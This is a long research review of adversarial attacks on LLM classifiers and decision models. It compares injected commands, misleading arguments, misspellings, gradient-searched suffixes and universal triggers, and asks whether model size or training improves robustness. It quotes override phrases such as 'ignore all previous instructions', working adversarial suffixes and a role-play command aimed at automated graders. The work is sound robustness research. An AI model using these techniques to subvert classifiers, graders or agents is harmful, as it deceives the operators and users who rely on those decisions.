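In a sample of 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time when the attacker had only one attempt and 43.2% of the time when the attacker could search. The first proposed rewording worked only 0.8% of the time, while the first command worked about a quarter of the time.

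Successful arguments and commands needed a median of 24 queries, the size of one batch of proposals, so at least half of these successes came from the first batch. Synonyms needed a median of 109 queries and misspellings 578. Paraphrases had a lower median, 18, but it covers only the few searches that succeeded. Misspellings and synonyms did worse than arguments and commands despite having larger budgets (1,024 and 256 queries, compared with 96), so a lack of attempts can't explain the difference.

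The gain from searching comes from both more attempts and feedback. A second study of Jev, *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), partly separates these effects. The researchers added background sentences that contained no instruction to choose an answer. They chose a wrong option in advance and counted only switches to that option. In one case, they added a sentence about consequences for later generations to a question about climate ethics. Jev gave the correct definition a probability of 0.97 before the addition and gave a wrong one 0.54 afterward.

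These are the success rates on 508 decisions that Jev originally got right.

| Added text | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One sentence, written without a target answer | 2.2 |
| One sentence, written to favor the target | 16.9 |
| Up to 64 independent attempts to favor the target | 48.0 |
| Up to 64 attempts that build on earlier ones | 61.4 |

More attempts raised the rate by 31 points. Building on earlier attempts, which also let the added text grow to several sentences, raised it by another 13. Repetition also contributed more than feedback in the attacks on fact-checking systems. The 2.2% in the first row is a control, and it shows that extra text seldom distracts Jev unless it favors a particular wrong answer.

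Three human annotators also checked 250 of these successful additions, without knowing which answer each one favored, whereas JevAdvBench relied on LLM reviewers. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 91.6% were natural, left the correct answer unchanged and contained no decisive evidence for another answer. The high success rates are therefore unlikely to come mainly from additions that changed the correct answer.

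### The same texts on other models

Hu and colleagues also tested the texts they had found by attacking Jev on eight open decision models, without searching for new ones. The texts changed 34.0% to 51.7% of these models' correct decisions. Rewording changed about 12% or less on every model, while context and arguments changed 54% to 91% and commands 44% to 84%. Context and arguments worked better than commands on seven of the eight models.

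These rates are lower bounds, since a search against each model would probably have found more successful texts. They don't show whether Jev is more or less robust than the others, because only Jev faced an adaptive attack. Three of the open models also had clean accuracies of only 49% to 55%, measured against labels that mostly began as Jev's answers, so their success rates were calculated from fewer questions.

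Results from Xu, Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary LLM classifiers share the weakness. They tested a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, without changing its weights, both through a typed interface like Jev's and as a plain classifier that compared the probabilities of numbered options. Added background redirected 72.6% of correct decisions with the typed interface and 64.9% with the plain classifier. The two sets of questions differed, so the gap between the rates means little.

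TypeSafe trained Jev with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in this case for accurate probabilities. None of the eight open models had this kind of training. To see whether it affects robustness, Hu and colleagues compared two further pairs of models. One pair was Decider-2b v8 and v10, which differ only in v10's 384 additional steps of reinforcement learning on web-browsing tasks. The attacks changed 45.7% of each model's decisions on the texts that were valid tests for both.

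In the other pair, StartLux AutoThink adds reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning to StartLux Instant. The attacks succeeded 2.6 points more often on AutoThink. The whole increase came from commands, whose success rate rose by 7.5 points. Because the two models differ in both reasoning and training, this comparison can't show which made AutoThink more susceptible to commands. The additional training included no adversarial examples in either pair, so these results provide little evidence about training aimed at resisting attacks.

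### Commands that almost never worked

Wu and Lim (2026) tested commands on the same version of Jev in *Decision Hijacking* and found that they rarely changed its decision. Their 510 cases come from a benchmark for AI agents, models that use software tools on a person's behalf. In each case, the agent has called a tool for the user, and the result contains a command from an attacker. Jev must then choose one of three actions, usually finishing the user's task, calling the same tool again, or calling the tool that the attacker wants.

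Jev chose the attacker's tool in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). When Wu and Lim added a demand to ignore all previous instructions before the command, Jev never chose that tool. They then had a program guided by Jev's probabilities try 24 variations of each command, and the success rate rose to 3.5%. On average, the highest probability found for the attacker's tool rose from 0.043 to 0.084, but this was seldom enough to change Jev's decision.

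The wording of the commands may explain part of the gap between this result and the 92.0% in JevAdvBench. Hu and colleagues had an LLM write new commands for each question, some disguised as part of the task. Wu and Lim's program only repeated an existing command a varying number of times and added fixed prefixes and suffixes. The wrong answers also differed in plausibility. "Balance" is at least a reasonable topic for a bank customer, whereas the attacker's tool usually had little to do with the user's request.

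The attacker's share of the input probably matters too. JevAdvBench added 30 to 180 words, far more than the ten-word message about virtual cards. Wu and Lim's commands were usually a small part of a longer tool result. In an exploratory analysis, they looked at the cases where Jev had clearly preferred a safe action before the search. The search succeeded in 1 of 468 cases where the command sat inside a longer result, but in 4 of 29 where the attacker had written most of the result. It succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev had no clear preference for a safe action.

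No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but they suggest that the 92.0% figure applies to commands tailored to the question and placed in a short input. Stock commands can also fail on other models. In 2025, GPT-4o followed at most 5.8% of them on any dataset.

### Commands to automated graders

Li, Zhou and colleagues (*GradingAttack*, 2026) compared a command with a meaningless string of characters. They tested both on seven open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that marked students' answers as correct or incorrect. The command told the model that it was in a role-playing game and had to pretend the answer was correct. The string was a suffix of 20 tokens, the small units into which a model divides text, chosen by a gradient-based search called GCG.

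Across five datasets, the command had average success rates of 38% to 49%, and the suffix 15% to 28%. Every reply with the grade the attacker wanted counted as a success, so these rates may include answers that the model would have graded that way without an attack.

The averages hide large differences between models. The command worked on 98% to nearly 100% of answers with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and on 53% to 81% with the 7-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. It worked on at most 8% with the version without this training. Training the model to follow instructions seems to have made it more likely to follow the attacker's too, though a model without that training may also fail to return a usable grade.

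On a set of exam questions, the command worked 49% of the time at the very end of the grading prompt, which a student normally doesn't control, but only 15% to 30% of the time next to the student's own answer. These figures appear to come from Llama 3.1 8B, on which the GCG suffix succeeded 16% of the time. The command's advantage over the suffix may therefore be much smaller for a real student than the averages suggest.

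### Is following a bad argument like misreading a typo?

The attack success rate counts both kinds of attack the same way, since in each case the correct label stays the same and the model's answer changes. But while the model should simply ignore a typo, it has to determine whether added text bears on the question, because real evidence can take the same form. If the bank customer had added "Sorry, I meant to ask for my balance", the right option would have changed.

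The two kinds of attack also transfer differently to other models. Misspellings changed 24.1% of Jev's decisions after hundreds of queries, but only 7% to 13% of the open models' decisions, so many of the misspellings probably exploited quirks of Jev. Flawed arguments worked better on five of the eight open models than on Jev. On choice questions, 71.0% of them led Jev to the specific wrong option the attacker wanted.

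This doesn't prove that the models follow the reasoning. Irrelevant background worked almost as well as a flawed argument on Jev, and an unsupported opinion worked more than half the time. Two of the open models choose an option by comparing numerical representations of the text and the options, which gives them little ability to follow an argument. Flawed arguments still changed 63% of one model's decisions and 55% of the other's.

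Part of the effect may therefore come from words associated with a wrong answer, such as repeated mentions of a balance. That would be closer to misreading a typo, because a superficial feature of the text would be changing the answer. Scrambling the logic of each argument while keeping its words could test this. If the scrambled version worked just as well, the reasoning would not be the cause of the error.

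Studies of chatbots under pressure from users also find that models give way without a good argument. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), plain repetition swayed models as much as fallacious or emotional appeals. Models rarely abandoned claims that were easy to check, but often deferred to the user when checking was hard. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested models over ten rounds of pressure. They changed their answer in 22.7% of trials when the other side only disagreed, and in 16.0% when it named a specific wrong answer. But naming an answer had a more lasting effect and left final accuracy slightly lower (84.1%, against 86.6% with disagreement alone). Both studies tested conversations rather than single classifications, so they support the comparison only loosely.

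A filter that searches for commands would stop few of these arguments. Only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments tested on Jev contained words that a simple filter would flag, and the others worked 77.6% of the time.

StartLux AutoThink was no better at rejecting bad arguments than the version without reasoning, although reasoning before answering might help a model do this. With its default settings, AutoThink reasons only when its most probable answer has a probability below 0.6. An argument that raises the probability of a wrong answer to 0.6 or higher therefore also prevents the model from reasoning.

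## Whether access to the model's internals explains the difference

Most prompt-based attackers see only a label or a probability, while an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which replacement should do the most harm. This difference in access doesn't explain why prompt-based attacks often fail, because success rates don't rise steadily with what the attacker can see. Gradients do save a great many queries, and feedback makes the same kind of edit more effective. But one attack with full access succeeded on only 2% of texts, because it allowed only very cautious edits. Sultana and colleagues saw only labels, yet fooled GPT-4o on most of the hateful tweets, toxic comments and false claims they tried.

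### How a gradient ranks replacements

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its input embedding. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss, which tells how fast the loss would rise if each of those numbers increased slightly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank every possible replacement at once. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token, e_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient at e_a. In the form that later attacks use, the estimated change in loss is

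$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top} g$$

If embeddings had two numbers instead of thousands, the word "contrived" in the film review quoted earlier might be (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient (0.6, −0.2). Replacing it with "engineered" at (1.6, 0.2) would change the embedding by (0.6, −0.3), so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.42. The last column of the table gives invented values for the change the attacker would find by running the model.

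| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| artificial | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| engineered | (1.6, 0.2) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| elaborate | (2.5, 0.0) | 1.00 | 0.15 |

One forward pass through the model gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every position. An attacker can then rank the possible character replacements using only multiplication. Without the gradient, the attacker has to test each replacement separately. For a news item of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, finding the best single change takes 200 × 69 = 13,800 queries.

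Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a small network that sorted news items into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about the Soweto township changed its classification from world news to science and technology. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the network misclassify more than 90% of items, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Random character changes made without the gradient did clearly worse, but they are a weak comparison because they don't involve a systematic search.

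### Why the ranking is only approximate

The formula assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line from one word to the next. In the table, "elaborate" has the highest estimate but raises the loss less than "engineered" does. If d is the step e_b − e_a, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss, the actual change is

$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) = g^{\top}d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd + \dots$$

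The estimate keeps only the first term. The other terms hardly matter for a tiny step, but replacing a word is a large step, and changing even one letter can be too. In the news network, the internal representation of "talk" misspelled as "taln" was closest to those of "tall" and "tale".

Attackers use the gradient to shortlist candidate edits, run the model on the best ones, and calculate a new gradient after each edit they accept. The search still tends to stay near its starting point. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) criticises gradient methods for leaving most possible suffixes unexplored, and instead uses reinforcement learning to sample whole suffixes and learn from their scores.

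### Internal changes that nobody can type

An attacker who has the model's weights can also change the embeddings directly instead of replacing words. This makes the search easier because the attacker can take small steps in any direction. But a spammer can only submit text, and most of the points these steps reach don't correspond to any token. A successful attack on embeddings therefore shows that the model is sensitive to such changes, but not that any message could cause them.

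Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, start from such points and convert them into text. At each of 4 to 10 positions after the prompt, they place a mixture of all the tokens v in the vocabulary:

$$\delta_k = \sum_v P_{k,v}\, e_v, \qquad P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v}+G_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((W_{k,u}+G_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

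W is a score that the attack adjusts by following the gradient, G is random noise, and τ is a temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the mixture on fewer tokens. At the end, the attack keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position, so a harmful mixture of 60% one token and 40% another loses the second token. Soor and colleagues lower the temperature only from 1.0 to 0.9, which does little to prevent this loss.

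The suffixes still reduced accuracy on three models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and suffixes trained on one model also worked on the others. Some of these models classified poorly even without the attack. TinyLlama, when given no worked examples, labeled only 45% of film reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing. The suffix also comes after the formatted prompt and just before "The answer is:", where an outside user normally can't write.

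An experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues shows how much changes to embeddings differ from changes to text. They trained one copy of their news network to withstand noise in its character embeddings and another to withstand real character edits. HotFlip fooled a network with neither kind of training 98% of the time, the copy trained on embedding noise 87%, and the copy trained on character edits 69%.

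### Two gradient attacks from 2022

A universal trigger is a short string that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different texts. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found such triggers without access to the classifiers they attacked. They used gradients to find strings that made RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, worse at guessing hidden words in ordinary text. They then added these strings to inputs for classifiers they had built by training RoBERTa-large further on 16 to 64 examples per class.

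The triggers often look like leftover text from web pages. "Videos Loading Replay" made one classifier label a false news story as real and another label a hateful tweet as harmless. Xu, Chen and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned misleading associations from badly cleaned web pages in its training data.

The five-token version had an average attack success rate of 49.9% across six tasks, counting an attack as successful if any of three triggers worked on a text. Three strings of five random words succeeded 17.7% of the time, so the gradient search added about 32 percentage points. The results also depended heavily on the template around the text. On news topics, the success rate averaged 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38 points across four templates.

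These classifiers answered by filling a blank in a template. Conventional classifiers, which add a separate output layer to the same kind of model, were not vulnerable to the triggers. The attack therefore seems to have relied on the similarity between guessing hidden words and classifying.

*PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) shares its name with the 2023 attack but has little else in common with it. The 2023 attack has an LLM rewrite the sample, while the 2022 method leaves the sample unchanged and uses gradients to choose five tokens for the template around it. The 2022 attacker therefore needs both the model's weights and control of the instruction.

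Shi and colleagues' attack reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy on film reviews from 89.8% to 33.0%. This 57-point drop overstates the harm to an ordinary template, because the 89.8% came from five tokens that another program had chosen to maximize accuracy. Shi and colleagues report no result for five random tokens. One of their templates contains the word "imperfect", which could also influence a person's answer about a film.

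Both attacks used gradients to find very damaging text for the models of 2022, but those models were much smaller than today's LLM classifiers and had extra training or specially fitted templates for each task.

### Success at each level of access

The table orders attacks by what the attacker sees. The percentages are shares of texts on which the attack fooled the classifier.

| Attacker sees | Classifier and texts | Attempts per text | Success (%) |
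|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small network, news, character edits (2017) | Search guided by gradients | Over 90 |
| Weights | Small network, film reviews, word edits (2017) | One or two words | 2 |
| Weights of the underlying model only | RoBERTa-large, six tasks (2022) | 3 triggers | 50 |
| Probabilities | Five BERT-era models, film reviews (2024) | 85–135 queries on average | 80–100 |
| Probabilities | Jev, nine datasets (2026) | Up to 2,000 queries | 32 |
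| Labels | GPT-4o, spam, abuse and false claims (2025) | Up to 8 rewrites | 25–92 |
| Nothing | GPT-4o, phishing emails (2025) | 1 rewrite | 4 |
| Nothing | Jev, stock commands (2026) | 1 command | 0 |

The two attacks without feedback succeeded on at most 4% of texts, but one attack with full access to the weights succeeded on only 2%. The sharpest contrast is between the two attacks in the 2017 paper. In the word-editing attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted only close synonyms with the same part of speech and did not change common function words. Even with the weights, they produced only 41 successful examples. So access to gradients helps little when the rules exclude nearly every replacement that would fool the classifier.

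The results for BERT-era models come from *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024), which reports query counts as well as errors. BERT-Attack changed two or three words and needed 85 to 135 queries on average. An attack that introduced typos changed fewer words and fooled the models 50% to 90% of the time, but needed 339 to 381 queries. A third attack, which replaced a word from a short, fixed list, needed only about two queries but worked just 10% to 40% of the time. All the rates are multiples of ten, so the samples may have been very small.

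Vitorino and colleagues argue that sending hundreds of similar queries to a real service would be impractical because the service could detect and block them. This argument is weaker for fast decision models when the service has no such check. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) sent 2,000 queries to Jev in about two minutes for roughly 10 cents. At that price, the 13,800 queries in the character example would cost about 70 cents. But trying 50,000 tokens at each of 40 positions would take two million queries and cost about $100 for a single edit, so gradients remain a large advantage when there are that many options.

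### Comparisons on the same model

The rows of the table differ in model, text and permitted edits, so they can't show what access itself contributes. Liu and colleagues offer a better comparison because they attacked Jev with and without feedback. Without feedback, stock commands such as "Please output no" never changed a correct decision in 10,240 tests on a limited set of emails. With feedback, they searched for a suffix of at most 32 tokens. Their program made random word-level edits to earlier suffixes, kept the 16 suffixes that most raised the probability of the wrong answer, and repeated.

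This search succeeded on 58 of 180 texts (32%) from nine datasets, after a median of 1,380 queries. Every search started from the phrase "question: is 'no' accurate", which fooled Jev on none of the texts from those datasets when used unchanged. Searches were still succeeding as they approached the limit of 2,000 queries, so a higher limit would probably raise the success rate.

Liu and colleagues also tried random edits without feedback on three emails, with 1,500 queries each. The probability of the wrong answer never rose above 0.07. Two kinds of search with feedback each succeeded on one of the three emails, and the better search reached 0.48 on the others. This supports the value of feedback, but the test was small. The random version also restarted from the same phrase every time, so it couldn't build up a larger change.

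Some searches failed even though a harmful suffix existed. On short descriptions of companies, searching for a suffix for each one separately succeeded only 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues then used about 32,000 queries to search for one suffix that would work on ten descriptions at once. They found "is 'no' accurate for category of question below", which fooled Jev on 63% of descriptions not used in the search. Both methods used only probabilities, so the separate searches failed because they were too short or got stuck, not because they lacked gradients.

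Tamber and colleagues come closest to isolating the value of gradients. They edited irrelevant or rejected texts so that scoring models would rank them first, using HotFlip's ranking, a language model's suggestions for replacement words, or random changes such as typos. All three attacks had access to the scores and could test up to 256 candidates per step for 512 steps. These are the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

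| Target | Gradient-ranked tokens | Language model's suggestions | Simple random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search model | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 99.7% (63) |
| Reranking model | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 94.2% (122) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 93.3% (98) |

Compared with a language model's suggestions, gradients halved the number of steps needed on the search model and cut it by about 30% on the reranking model. On the reward model, which scores chatbot replies, the suggestions needed about half as many steps as gradients. With such a large budget, all three methods nearly always succeeded. An attacker with few queries would benefit more from gradients, at least on the first two models.

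None of these three attacks used a prompted LLM to write the text. In *GradingAttack*, a written command succeeded more often on average than a gradient-based suffix. But neither study compares gradient attacks with LLM rewording on the same classifier, under the same limits on changes in meaning and number of queries, so the gap between the two methods in separate papers could come from differences in the models, the permitted edits or the number of attempts.

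In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) attacked multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Word replacements chosen with the help of the model's probabilities lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B by 22 points. Paraphrases written by another LLM and selected using only the models' answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6 points, or by 10 after that LLM was trained on its earlier successes. The paraphrasing attack had less information, but it also targeted a newer model and favored paraphrases that left other models' answers unchanged, so access alone may not explain its smaller effect.

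### Losing the effect on another model

An attacker may have full access to one model but none to the target. An attack developed on the first model can then fail on the target because the two make different mistakes, however good the original search was. PromptRobust's low figure for GPT-4, for example, came from instructions found by attacking ChatGPT.

Dubrovsky and colleagues measured this loss on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They attacked each model and gave the altered questions to the other two. Word replacements lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points on the model under attack and 6 or 7 points on the others. For typos, the averages were about 12 and 3 points. About three fifths of the drop in accuracy from word replacements and three quarters of the drop from typos therefore did not transfer to another model. The test had only 285 questions, so one point represents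 about three answers.

They also searched for edits that would harm only one model, accepting an edit only if the other two models still answered correctly. Word replacements found this way lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. The ordinary attack had left Mistral at 47%, so sparing the other models did not weaken the attack on Mistral. Many harmful edits apparently exploit a weakness of one particular model, and an attacker who finds them on a substitute model will overestimate their effect on the target.

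Other attacks lose much less of their effectiveness when used on a different model. The triggers that Xu, Chen and colleagues found on RoBERTa-large succeeded 41% of the time against classifiers built on BERT-large, compared with 49.9% on RoBERTa-large. Both models were trained to guess hidden words in overlapping text, which may explain why they shared the weakness. In JevAdvBench, flawed arguments also transferred well between models, but misspellings did not.

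An attack can also become less effective when the model stays the same but the question changes. Liu and colleagues applied each of their nine suffixes to the eight other datasets, where Jev had to answer different questions. The average success rate was 18%, compared with 43% on new texts from the suffix's own dataset. However, one suffix, found on scientific papers, succeeded on 90% to 100% of texts in five other datasets. An attacker could find such a suffix on one service and use it on another without sending the second any test queries.

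The form of the answer mattered even more in the email tests. Each request asked Jev the same thing twice, as a yes-or-no statement and as a choice between "yes" and "no". In repeated queries with the 11 successful suffixes, the yes-or-no answer was wrong 31 times out of 33 and the choice only once. The search that found these suffixes had targeted the yes-or-no answer. When Liu and colleagues targeted the choice, they found a different suffix that worked on it.

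## Whether larger or differently trained models resist better

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so we can't tell from PromptAttack's failure on the newer model which difference mattered. Newer models may be larger, trained to follow instructions, trained on altered examples, or able to reason before answering. In experiments that vary one of these at a time, training on altered examples has the clearest effect. Size helps only on some tasks, and instruction tuning may make a classifier more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Reasoning looks promising, but most of the evidence comes from tasks other than text classification.

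### Size with everything else held fixed

A larger model might resist attacks better because it can use more of the clues in a text. If a classifier relies on one word to recognise a negative review, an attacker can mislead it by replacing that word. A classifier that also uses the rest of the review may still classify it correctly. But when a model uses more clues, an attacker also has more clues to fake.

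Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size on Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so size is almost the only difference between them. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a classification layer and trained it on 20,000 examples of each task. Their results therefore apply to trained classifiers, which may behave differently from models that classify using only a prompt.

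The six tasks included spotting spam emails, judging film reviews, checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer. Each attack added a meaningless suffix to the text. The main attack, GCG, used gradients to improve a ten-token suffix, testing 128 replacements per round. It ran for ten rounds on the spam, review and password tasks and for two on the others.

On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, its success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare word lengths, model size made no difference to the success rate. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and on judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful, but not on spam.

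Accuracy on unaltered emails doesn't explain this pattern, because the smallest and largest Pythia models both labeled at least 98% of them correctly. A classifier can therefore be almost perfect on unaltered emails and still be easy to attack.

Howe and colleagues also measured how success grows with the attacker's computation. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on one text, as a share of the computation that went into the model's original training. They fitted this relationship:

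$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and a determines how fast extra computation raises them. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time. If a is 0.5, using 100 times as much computation multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to 53%. If a is 0.25, the rate rises to only 26%. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra computation helped the attacker less. Spam was again an exception under BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix without using gradients.

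### Larger decision models and commands

More recent models show a similar split. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 decision models on 141 altered texts and 374 injected commands. They made the altered texts by attacking Jev with misspellings, word replacements and rephrasing. They then favored texts and commands that fooled several of six models, so the results apply to unusually effective attacks.

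The table compares sizes within four families that played no part in that selection. It gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

| Model | Altered texts: clean | Altered texts: attacked | Commands: clean | Commands: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneJev 4B | 76.6 | 57.4 | 77.5 | 39.3 |
| OneJev 9B | 85.8 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 42.8 |
| OneJev 27B | 87.2 | 62.4 | 89.6 | 8.3 |
| Imajev 4B | 74.8 | 55.4 | 73.6 | 50.8 |
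| Imajev 9B | 73.4 | 60.4 | 83.2 | 25.3 |
| StandardOne 3B | 77.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 47.1 |
| StandardOne 8B | 84.4 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 41.2 |
| Decision-2.0 9B | 85.1 | 61.7 | 79.1 | 58.6 |
| Decision-2.0 27B | 87.9 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 40.4 |

The largest model in each family was the most accurate on altered texts, scoring 3 to 9 points higher than the smallest, but much of this lead existed before the attack. In two families, the largest model lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the smallest model did, and in the other two it lost a larger share.

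By contrast, when the attack was a command, the largest model in each of the four families had the lowest accuracy. OneJev 27B's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 8.3%. Larger models may be better at recognising what a command asks for, and so more likely to obey it. Models in the same family can also differ in their training, so size may not be the whole cause. Still, these results don't support the idea that larger models are generally safer from prompt-based attacks.

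### What training on altered examples adds

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore alterations to a text by training it on altered texts with their correct labels. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked texts. They made the attack stronger as training went on because the early attack soon stopped working.

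On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more of it.

How far this protection extends depends on how similar the new attack is to the one used in training. Training against GCG also protected the models from BEAST, a weaker attack. During training, the harmful string always came at the end. When Howe and colleagues put it 90% of the way through a spam email instead, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model size resisted reliably. So these models may also fail when a spammer rewrites the whole message, although Howe and colleagues didn't test that.

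Training on weak attacks also gives models limited protection against stronger ones. GCG still succeeded up to 75% of the time against small models that had been trained on random strings, compared with more than 95% before that training, and larger models improved even less.

Some training methods save computation by changing the model's internal representation of the words instead of the text. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compares such methods on BERT-generation models. In one of its tests, a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% with or without this training, and under TextBugger it rose only from 38.0% to 40.1%. Training with embedding noise also protected the 2017 news classifier less well than training on real character edits.

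### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation also doubles the computation the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training would increase the computation needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would have more than they needed.

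At every level of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack than smaller ones. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates beyond 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker keeps using methods similar to those in training.

The comparison also measures the compute needed to attack one text against the compute needed for all of training. A defender trains the model once, while a spammer has to repeat the attack for each message unless one suffix works on many. An attacker without the weights also has to query the model, and a service can limit or refuse those queries. For both reasons, the defender is in a better position than the slope suggests.

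### How AdvGLUE++ was built

Most tests of newer LLMs reuse stored adversarial examples instead of running new attacks on each model. One of the largest sets is AdvGLUE++, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DecodingTrust* because GPT-4 had done well on the older AdvGLUE. They took examples from the public development sets of five GLUE tasks, including film reviews, duplicate questions and inference, and ran five word-level attacks on them, including TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The attacks searched for edits that lowered the probability that three open models, Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B, assigned to the correct label.

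Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts. These are the average accuracies in percent, with the AdvGLUE++ figures averaged over the three source models.

| Model | Clean | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.3 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE++ because its starting accuracy was higher, but it lost slightly more, 28 points against 26. The clean accuracy figures are only approximate. The published drops for all three source models imply the same clean accuracy, which matches the figure for AdvGLUE's original texts, so Wang and colleagues may not have measured it on the original texts of AdvGLUE++.

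### Recent scores without a starting point

Results from 2025 don't show steady improvement since then. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) measured the accuracy drop in percentage points on three AdvGLUE++ tasks.

| Model | Film reviews | Duplicate questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
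| Llama 2 13B, chat | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.2 | 63.9 | 33.9 |

The larger model lost more in eight of the nine comparisons. Llama 2 13B had also done worse than the 7B version against PromptAttack. Qwen2.5, the newer family, lost more than 60 points on detecting duplicate questions.

These drops are hard to interpret because Asante and colleagues don't give clean accuracy beside them, and a model that was already guessing has little accuracy to lose. The base version of Llama 2 7B lost only 0.1 points on film reviews, but lost 34.5 after further training on mathematics. That training may have improved the model's clean accuracy, leaving more for the attack to remove. It is unlikely to have made the model vulnerable to synonyms.

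Their compression experiments have the same problem. Removing much of the detail in Qwen2.5 7B's weights reduced its drop on film reviews from 21.9 points to almost zero. They interpret this as better robustness, but a model too damaged to judge reviews would produce the same result.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) assesses more than 50 models with a platform that includes 38,054 AdvGLUE++ texts, and names GPT-4o's susceptibility to adversarial attacks as a notable weakness. Its score is accuracy on the altered texts alone, so it doesn't show how many of the originals a model would have got wrong. DecisionRobust publishes accuracy on both original and altered texts for 2026 models, but it uses different texts. Recent AdvGLUE++ results that give both accuracies for the same model are missing.

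### Instruction tuning can work in both directions

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks described in words. It could protect a classifier by exposing it to different wordings and teaching it to answer with one of the permitted labels. But it also trains the model to follow instructions in the prompt, and an attacker can write part of the prompt.

The chat versions of Llama 2, which had instruction tuning and safety training, lost more accuracy than the base versions in five of the six comparisons above. Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models comply with the attack because they follow instructions. That doesn't fit the test well, since AdvGLUE++ replaces and misspells words but adds no commands. The chat models also had higher clean accuracy, which could explain at least part of the difference.

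Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, more closely compared Google's T5 with Flan-T5, a version instruction-tuned on more than a thousand tasks. Both remained vulnerable on film reviews, and the researchers concluded that instruction tuning can make a model easier to mislead. Evidence from automated graders also points this way, since Qwen2.5 followed injected commands far more often with instruction tuning than without it.

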